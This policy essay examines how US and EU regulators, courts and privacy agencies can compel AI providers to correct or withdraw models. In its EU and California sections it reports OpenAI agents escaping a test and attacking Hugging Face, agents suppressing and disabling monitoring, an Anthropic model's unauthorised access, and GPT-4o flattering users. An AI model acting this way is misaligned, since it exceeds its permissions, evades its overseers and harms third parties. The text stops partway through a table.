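Advice can work very quickly when the adviser and the company want the same thing. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes a team of specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity who work with the developers. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. Together these could let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it repaired them within one business day, much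 less time than a regulator would need to draft an order.

The testers could do this because OpenAI gave them access to the system. A company may hesitate to show unfinished work to a body that can fine it for what it finds, and its lawyers may insist on reviewing every answer. A body that can only advise avoids most of these problems. There is also less to litigate, since a company can decline advice it disagrees with. And an adviser can raise a suspicion before it has evidence that would satisfy a judge, which matters when nobody yet understands a fault.

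However, OpenAI already had strong reasons to fix a security hole in its own product. Companies are much less likely to follow advice when the change is expensive and mainly benefits other people. From about 1970 the NTSB urged American railways to install systems that stop a train automatically when the driver fails to. Many railways did not, because the equipment cost billions of dollars. In 2008, after nearly four decades of this advice, a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people and Congress made the systems compulsory on many lines. The railways finished installing them in 2020, after several deadline extensions.

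Burdensome corrections to a model might include retraining it, withdrawing a popular feature or accepting many more refusals of harmless requests. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) similarly argues that voluntary review lets government and industry exchange information, but that accountability also needs standards, independent evaluation and a way to check conduct against promises. The organisation runs industry self-regulation programmes, so it has an interest in recommending independent self-regulation as part of the answer, but its point about review holds regardless of who provides the remedy.

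### Advice with an order behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine persuasion and punishment in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at its wide base and rises through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and licence suspension to permanent loss of the licence at the tip. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up only if the company resists, and moves back down if it then cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that punishing a willing company breeds resentment, while endless persuasion rewards a cynical one. Most cases should end at persuasion because companies know the regulator can escalate.

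A small calculation shows the logic. Let a repair cost a company C, let the fine for refusing be F, and let p be the chance that the regulator escalates if the company ignores its advice. After escalation the company pays the fine and makes the repair anyway. A company that cares only about money follows the advice if:

C < p(F + C)

If a repair costs $10 million and the fine is $30 million, the company follows the advice once it puts the chance of escalation above 25%. If it puts that chance at zero, it makes only the repairs it wants to make. This calculation leaves out the company's earnings from delay, which raise the threat needed, and its concern for its reputation, which lowers the threat needed.

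A tax experiment directly tested persuasion against threat, although on households. For the 1994 tax year, Minnesota's revenue department sent one random group of taxpayers letters appealing to their sense of duty, and told another that it would examine their next returns closely. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian found in 2001 that the appeals had little or no effect. People with low and middle incomes reported more tax when warned. High earners who were warned reported less than similar people who were not, possibly because they saw the return as an opening bid in a negotiation with the auditors. Large AI companies also have skilled advisers and room to negotiate, so a vague threat may work less well on them than on an ordinary taxpayer.

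The evidence supports the claim in part. Threats help most with expensive changes, such as train control, and are often unnecessary for cheap repairs. The claim also does not require the same body to advise and punish. The NTSB can investigate and criticise freely because the FAA issues the orders, and an AI testing institute could likewise keep companies' trust by leaving orders to a regulator. But the regulator may not act on the adviser's findings, as the twelve years after TWA 800 suggest. Requiring the regulator to respond publicly by a deadline would at least show when this was happening.

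American policy towards AI models in 2026 relies mostly on voluntary testing and promises, but the government has shown that it can also take severe measures. Its order of June 12 followed a request that Anthropic had refused. For most faults in a model, federal AI policy offers little between voluntary measures and severe ones. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will rarely dare to use it, and that companies know this. A government might cut off a model it considers a danger to national security, but it is unlikely to cut one off for flattering its users, so the threat gives the provider little reason to take advice about flattery.

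## The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act contains the middle steps that American federal policy lacks. The European Commission can question the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model, request a change and fine a provider that refuses. Under Article 88, only the Commission may enforce the Act's rules on these models, which it does through its AI Office. A national regulator that discovers a fault in a model can only ask the Commission to use its powers.

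The Act covers providers in any country that place models on the EU market. They must document their models and have a policy on copyright, though the duties are lighter for open-source models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

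### From information request to fine

The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation that the provider has to keep and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. As Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to answer. It can also fine a provider for a false or misleading answer.

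If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, even beyond the access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests, which makes it harder for the provider to train the model to pass them.

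Once the Commission has found a problem, *Article 93* lets it request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- compliance with the provider's basic duties, such as documentation and copyright;
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it.

These categories fit some faults badly, such as the flattery in GPT-4o. The flattery breached no duty to keep documents, so the first category would not apply. The second requires a systemic risk, which the Act defines as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. ChatGPT had the scale, but much weaker models can also flatter people, so OpenAI could have argued that the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities. The third category does not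 explicitly require a systemic risk. On a literal reading, the Commission could find it easier to justify asking for the model's withdrawal than for its repair, although EU law would still require the measure to be proportionate.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has to show that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer an information request properly, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

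Before fining anyone, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. Three weeks is a short time to answer a technical case built on access to a model's weights, but the Commission can extend the deadline. The provider also gets access to the evidence, though only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see most of the confidential parts. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission itself has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

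### Why the Act calls an order a request

Article 93 uses the verb "request" even for a recall. According to a recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, the provider's duties should be "enforceable" through such requests. The word is still accurate, because nothing changes until the provider carries out the request. If the provider refuses, the Commission must open separate proceedings and prove its case before it can impose a fine.

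The wording could matter in court because EU courts can annul acts that have binding legal effects. A provider that wanted to challenge an Article 93 request immediately would argue that the threat of a fine makes the request binding. The Commission might reply that the provider should wait and contest the fine. No court has yet decided the point. If the provider had to wait, it could either make a change it considers unlawful or risk a fine of 3% of its turnover to get a ruling.

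### Turning an offer into an obligation

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Suppose an evaluation shows that a hosted model helps users attack hospital networks. The provider offers to install a new safety classifier within 30 days, to block 99% of a set of test requests, and to give the AI Office's testers access for a year. If the Commission accepts, the provider avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets a precise target without having to design the repair. That is a considerable advantage because the provider's engineers know far better than officials which layer of the service to change.

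The weakness is that the provider writes the first draft of the commitments, so it may offer the repair that costs it least. If the Commission has too few engineers, it may be unable to tell whether a better repair exists. The implementing regulation gives some protection by allowing the Commission to reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the information behind the decision was misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

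A broken commitment may be harder to punish than it was in the Microsoft browser case, because breaking a commitment is not one of the four grounds for a fine in Article 101. The Commission could treat the breach as a refusal to carry out an Article 93 measure, or reopen the case and prove the original infringement, but the provider would have grounds to contest a fine.

### Emergency measures

An ordinary evaluation and dialogue could take months. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

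This is the closest the rules for models come to an explicit order, but its legal basis is open to doubt. The Commission wrote the implementing regulation itself, using a power in the Act to set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for evaluations and fines. The Act's chapter on models does not mention interim measures, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provides for them in its main text. A provider facing an emergency ban could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislature had not granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it seek a restriction or withdrawal and that the regulation only settles how to do this quickly. A ban would do the provider the most damage in its first days, so the provider would have a strong reason to challenge it in court immediately.

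### The separate route for AI systems

The Act treats AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, more like ordinary products than it does general-purpose models. Under Article 20, the provider of a high-risk system that has reason to think the system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the firms that distribute and use it. This duty applies even if no official has found the fault. The chapter on general-purpose models has no such general duty, although providers of models with systemic risk must keep reducing those risks.

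If the provider does nothing, national market surveillance authorities can act under Article 79. An authority that finds a risky system breaking the rules must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period the authority sets, of at most 15 working days. Sector-specific product law can shorten that period. If the company misses the deadline, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans. A simpler procedure covers formal faults, such as a missing declaration of conformity.

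If a provider refuses to comply, a national authority's next step is thus a legal ban, whereas the Commission would normally fine a model provider. The difference matters most for a rich provider that would rather pay than comply.

The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall also come from product law. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to have a system that deployers already have returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Both definitions refer to AI systems, although Article 93 applies the terms to models. The distinction almost disappears for a hosted model, because the provider can stop supply and use together by shutting off access. It is crucial for open weights, because users keep their copies after downloads stop. The definitions require only an attempt and don't set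 a share of copies that it must reach. A provider could therefore take a measure that "aims" at disabling the model by deleting the download page and asking users to erase their copies, even if thousands of copies kept running.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, partly joined the two routes. The Commission now has exclusive power over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The first group includes ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. Exceptions leave some systems with national authorities.

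For the systems it supervises, the Commission can carry out inspections, make commitments binding and formally decide that a company has not complied. It can also impose periodic penalties, which grow until the company complies. Article 101 does not let it impose periodic penalties on model providers. The new powers are therefore stronger than the older ones, but they enforce the rules for systems, the most demanding of which do not yet apply.

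### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months but withdrew nothing already in force.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; the AI Office's new powers over certain AI systems |
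| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Enforcement for models already on the market before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The duty to correct in Article 20 is one of the delayed rules. Until December 2027, the article does not require a company to repair recruitment software that discriminates, though laws against discrimination still apply. Not all national authorities are ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 (2026) cites in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

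The transition for older models leaves another gap. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that full enforcement for these models begins only in August 2027. They would have included the version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025. The gap will probably matter more for old open-weight models that people continue to run, because frontier providers often replace their hosted models.

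### Models used only inside a company

A company can use a powerful model to write its software or do its research without ever selling access to it, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers such a model. The rules apply to providers that place a model on the market, which the Act defines as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. Read literally, the rules do not cover a model that never leaves the company. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

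The law can arguably be read more widely, because Recital 97 excludes models used for "purely internal processes" only where these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might be essential to that product, and so not be excluded. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but cannot create a duty that the law's articles do not contain, so the question probably needs a court ruling or an amendment.

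The issue became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release played the largest part. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, while the incident was under way. Because a marketed model was involved, the Commission has a firmer basis for asking about the whole incident. If only the internal model had been involved, the Commission might have had no right to a report.

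Even where the Act requires providers to report a "serious incident", its definition of the term may leave some incidents out. The definition was written for AI systems rather than models, and it covers harm to property, which may mean only physical property. The Commission's guidelines extend it to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. The Commission's legal powers are also of little use when it does not know about a fault. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not an earlier one, in May, on RubyGems, a library of software packages.

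Even under a wider reading, the Commission could not sensibly ask a company to withdraw a model from a market that the model never entered. It would have to ask the company to change its internal safeguards instead, and check them on the company's premises or through access that the company grants.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first information requests in the last week of August 2026, about three weeks after it gained its powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying they were sent "this week", and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, adds that the documents were titled "Simple request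 for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple" request without being fined, but the AI Act makes no such exception.

More than 30 providers received these requests, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). One set of questions concerned safety and security, and the other concerned copyright and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies that had not already been in informal contact with the AI Office, so they were closer to a survey of the industry than to a response to particular faults.

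On September 11, after further reports about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission does not usually mention recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was describing what the law allows and did not announce a measure against anyone.

In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more pointed questions about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter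 #115* (2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By December 6, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had announced no Article 93 request and no fine against any model provider. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. They thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts dispute this because both incidents happened during testing.

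Four months is too short to call this a failure. Formal proceedings against large companies in other fields of EU law routinely last years, and the Commission needs facts before it can choose a remedy. But no provider is yet known to have changed a model because of Article 93, so the speed and precision of the procedure remain untested.

Staffing is a more immediate worry. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each provider that received a request in August. The unit can hire outside experts, but many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them, and the independence rules require the Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

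In a November letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They also asked for more capacity to verify what providers report, because the strictest duties depend largely on the companies' own declarations. The second request seems more useful at present, because a Commission that cannot check a provider's account will struggle to justify a recall or to know when a less drastic repair would be enough.

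The procedural rules for the AI Office's newer powers over AI systems are unfinished. The Commission published a draft on October 12 and planned to adopt it by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's rules on access to evidence and time limits for fines. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also asks for deadlines that treat the parties equally and better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. That protection has practical value whatever one thinks of the institute's aims, because a customer or employee who fears exposure may never report a fault that needs correcting.

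### Whether the fines are large enough

The Commission's main sanction against a model provider is money, so its power depends partly on whether refusing is cheaper than complying. A provider that can pay the fine and keep the model unchanged has more to gain from refusing than one that must make the repair anyway. For such a provider, a fine F imposed with probability p outweighs a compliance cost C only if:

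pF > C

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If the correction costs €100 million, p must exceed 100/600, or one sixth. The table gives the minimum probability for other costs, and for a fine set at a quarter of the maximum.

| Cost of complying | Fine of €600 million | Fine of €150 million |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| €100 million | 16.7% | 66.7% |
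| €300 million | 50% | No probability is enough |
| €1 billion | No probability is enough | No probability is enough |

Installing a new classifier might belong in the first row, where even a small chance of a fine would justify it. Withdrawing a flagship model could belong in the last row, because C includes the revenue the provider loses. The threat of a fine is therefore weakest for the most severe measure in Article 93.

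Before a company pays the maximum fine, the Commission must learn of the fault, prove an infringement, decide to impose that fine on a powerful foreign company, and win in court. If each of these steps has an independent 60% chance, p is only 13%, below the required one in six. Delay weakens the threat further, because a company that discounts future money at 10% a year treats a €600 million fine four years away as about €410 million today. This raises the required probability from 17% to 24%.

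Other considerations favour compliance. If the provider must make the correction as well as pay, the threshold falls to one seventh (100/700). A public finding that a model is dangerous may also lose the provider customers, and a provider that ignores one request can expect less patience with the next. For small companies the fine is already heavy. The maximum is €15 million for any provider with an annual turnover below €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of it.

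Periodic penalties would give large companies more reason to comply. PPC Land reports that the Commission's new penalties for AI systems are 5% a day. If that means 5% of average daily turnover, as in the Digital Services Act, a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would owe up to about €2.7 million for each day it refused to comply. The total would pass €100 million after 37 days and €600 million after about seven months, without the Commission having to open new cases. Parliament and the member states gave the Commission this power over chatbots and other AI systems in 2026 but did not change the fine for the underlying models.

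## Orders from courts, consumer agencies and privacy regulators

The European Commission has powers that legislators wrote specifically for AI models. Other public bodies have used older laws on unfair business practices, nuisance and privacy to force changes to models. Some of these laws let a court or regulator order almost anything that would end a breach. But the court or regulator must first establish that the company broke a law written for other purposes.

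### California's suit against OpenAI

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Abatement means removing a public nuisance, and a court can order the person responsible to remove it or pay for its removal. Under the California Civil Code's *General Principles* (2009), a nuisance includes anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Typical examples are a polluted stream and a blocked road.

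On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with safeguards left out or removed, while assuring the public that it kept strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

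Both laws apply whether or not a company has put a model on the market, so California can sue over experimental models that OpenAI used only internally. The EU's AI Act may not cover those models.

In its suit against OpenAI, California wants an injunction, abatement, the surrender of profits from the alleged practices, and $2,500 for each violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000. But a court can also count misleading statements to the public. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.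 The claim that OpenAI misled people could therefore cost it far more than the claim about the attacks.

For correcting a model, the injunction matters more than the money. The California Business and Professions Code's *Injunctive Relief* (2023) allows a court to make whatever orders "may be necessary" to prevent an unfair practice, including appointing a receiver, who takes charge of money or property under the court's supervision. A company that intentionally breaks such an injunction owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. The maximum for a breach lasting a year is about $2.2 million, which a frontier company could easily pay. Contempt of court is a stronger threat, because a California judge can jail a person who refuses to do something the court has ordered until they do it. That person could be an executive with the power to carry out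 the order.

### What the lead paint case allows a court to do

California's most useful precedent concerns lead paint. A trial court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint from homes in ten cities and counties. The California Court of Appeal upheld much of that decision in *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), holding that a court could call the paint a public nuisance even though no statute or regulation had declared it unlawful. That holding helps California against OpenAI, since few laws specify how a company must contain an AI agent during a test.

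In the paint case, the state still had to prove that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing of the danger. Making a defective product or failing to warn about it was not enough. The judges inferred this knowledge from what leading companies in the industry "must have known", including the contents of a 1910 congressional hearing and a 1914 trade speech.

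Bonta's case includes similar evidence. The state points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That may be a weak defence, because the paint companies could be held liable without knowing about any particular poisoned child. OpenAI has a better argument that running an experiment that goes wrong is different from promoting a dangerous use. The state can reply that OpenAI ran the agents itself, which connects it more directly to the harm than a paint company's advertisements did. No California appeal court has yet decided whether the nuisance law covers AI agents.

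The paint case also shows how a judge can supervise a complicated repair. The trial court created a fund under a knowledgeable receiver, kept authority over the plan, and required any money left after four years to go back to the companies. It could have ordered the companies to remove the paint themselves, but the appeal judges thought this would have been hard to oversee.

That arrangement would work poorly in OpenAI's case, because only its staff can readily rebuild its test environment, whereas any competent contractor can strip paint from a house. A judge would probably have to order the company to do the work and appoint an independent monitor with engineers to check it. The monitor would need access to systems that OpenAI regards as secret, and the company has already resisted giving the state information. According to the complaint, it answered subpoenas with public material, blog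 posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

An abatement order deals only with future harm, so it could not compensate Hugging Face for the attack. It must also match the harm the defendant caused. The appeal judges told the trial court to shrink the paint fund because the evidence did not connect the companies' conduct to lead paint in homes built after 1950.

Delay is a greater problem when the technology changes quickly. The paint suit began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. A court can act much sooner by issuing a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial, but the state must show that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order.

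### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said it would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards.

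The complaint about being singled out has some merit as a policy argument, because an injunction against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. It is weaker as a legal defence, because a company usually cannot excuse a nuisance by pointing to others that cause the same one.

In August OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning (Holtzclaw, 2026, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). OpenAI could argue that these changes leave a court nothing to correct. The Unfair Competition Law covers a company that "has engaged" in an unfair practice, but California courts generally want evidence that a past wrong is likely to recur before they issue an injunction. The state's 80 incidents help to show that likelihood, as does OpenAI's disclosure in October, reported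 by Boone, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

A judge or a settlement could also turn OpenAI's promises into binding terms. The terms would need to be more precise than the promises, because a court could not easily tell whether a test environment was "more isolated". They could, for example, bar agents from reaching the public internet without written approval from a named official, which a court could verify.

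Other states are using similar laws against ChatGPT itself. Boone counted at least eight that had sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and suicide. Florida sued in June 2026. Its ten counts include unfair trade practices, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. If several states win, OpenAI could receive injunctions with different terms. It might then apply the strictest terms everywhere, or offer different versions of ChatGPT in different states.

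### Deleting models built on unlawfully gathered data

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than any state by making companies destroy models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and more specific laws, such as the one protecting children's privacy online. It justifies deletion by arguing that a company should not keep what it made from data it had no right to use.

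Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and that it had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. It used some of the pictures to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete three things:

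- the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts;
- the numerical face descriptions it had made without users' express consent;
- the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

The company, by then called Paravision, had 90 days to destroy the models and confirm this to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The settlement included no fine. Paravision said it had already launched a newer face recognition model that used none of the app's data, so it remained in the face recognition business after the order removed the earlier models.

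In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company had collected children's data without properly notifying their parents or getting their consent. WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and confirm the destruction in a sworn statement.

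The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. A 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any models or algorithms built from them, and tell other firms that had received the material to do the same.

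The Rite Aid settlement also required the company to test any future automated biometric surveillance system and assess its risk of false matches before using it. If the company could not control the risks, it had to stop using the system. These requirements come closer to a standard for a system's behaviour than the Everalbum and Kurbo orders do, although they set no maximum error rate.

A sworn statement is an easy form of proof to obtain, and lying in one is a crime. It works reasonably well when a small company has a few models and knows where they are. It is less convincing when many employees and contractors have copies, because the person who signs may overlook one. The FTC can demand records and later compliance reports, but none of these settlements required an outside expert to search the company's machines.

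Deletion has an advantage over finer corrections because nobody has to show that a model has lost the influence of particular data, which is technically much harder. But deletion can be out of proportion to the fault. If one in a thousand of the photos used to train a model was unlawful, the company would also lose the value of the other 999, and its customers would lose a model that might be working perfectly. That loss was tolerable for a photo app but would be enormous for a frontier model that hundreds of millions of people use. The FTC has never ordered the deletion of a frontier model.

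Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on a company that contested it. A company with a model worth billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to contest such an order.

### The FTC after the 2025 change of policy

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate customer reviews. The order had banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing such reviews. The commissioners said that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law, and that the order burdened innovation without enough benefit to consumers.

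The decision makes the FTC less likely to act against a general tool on the grounds that some customers might misuse it. It undermines the deletion orders less, because those concerned what the companies themselves had done with people's data or with a faulty system. The Everalbum order runs until 2041. The FTC has also kept strict rules on children's data. When it revised them in 2025, it said that a company generally needs separate parental consent before disclosing a child's personal information to others for training AI.

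In 2026, the agency still has the legal theory behind model deletion, but it is under political instructions to show restraint toward AI companies. Another deletion order seems more likely to come from a case about a child's data than from one about a chatbot's answers.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

European privacy regulators have more explicit powers. Under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can order a company to bring its use of personal data into line with the law "in a specified manner and within a specified period". They can also restrict or ban that use, and they do not need to go to court first to do either.

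Italy's regulator, the Garante, used this power on March 30, 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details. It ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no evident legal basis for collecting their data to train its models, gave out inaccurate information about them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy the next day.

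On April 11 the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do for the order to be lifted. Most of the demands had a deadline of April 30:

| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data, including the data of people who do not use ChatGPT | Published a fuller notice |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | Added an online form |
| Let people have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was impossible | Offered erasure, and said that correction was technically impossible at the time |
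| Rely on consent or "legitimate interest", not a contract, to justify training | Relied on legitimate interest |
| Ask users' ages, and plan a stronger check by the end of May | Asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent |

ChatGPT returned 29 days after the original order, on April 28. This was fast for regulation. The Garante could reach the provider, the service was hosted, and the demands were specific. OpenAI was also losing users every day it did not comply.

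Nearly all the changes were to the service around the model. OpenAI rewrote notices, added forms and asked users about their age before they could chat, but it did not have to retrain the model. Data about Italians used in training before March 2023 continued to influence answers to users in other countries. The demand for accuracy came closest to addressing the model's own behaviour, and it was the one demand OpenAI said it could not fully meet. The Garante accepted erasure instead because its order had allowed for this.

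The penalty came much later than the correction. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The annulment came almost three years after OpenAI had made the changes, so it did not undo the correction. But it shows that a regulator can get a quick correction from a case that later fails in court. This will worry anyone who thinks a mistaken order could do serious damage before a judge reviews it.

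Italy probably could not repeat its 2023 action against OpenAI in the same way. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so each national regulator could act against it. Since February 2024, its Irish subsidiary has been responsible for European users' data, which makes Ireland's regulator the lead authority. Other regulators can still take urgent measures in their own countries, but only for up to three months.

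The order's effect also depended on the company wanting to stay in Italy. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the companies behind DeepSeek, which had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

Europe's national privacy regulators may yet go further and order companies to erase models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings these regulators together, said they could do so if a model was developed with unlawfully processed data and milder measures were not enough. Such orders would resemble the FTC's deletion orders but would not require the company's agreement.

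### What newer AI statutes let an authority order

Several governments have since passed rules specifically for AI. Some of these rules let an authority order a correction, while others only let it penalise a company for failing to publish or report something.

| Law | Who can order | What they can order | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
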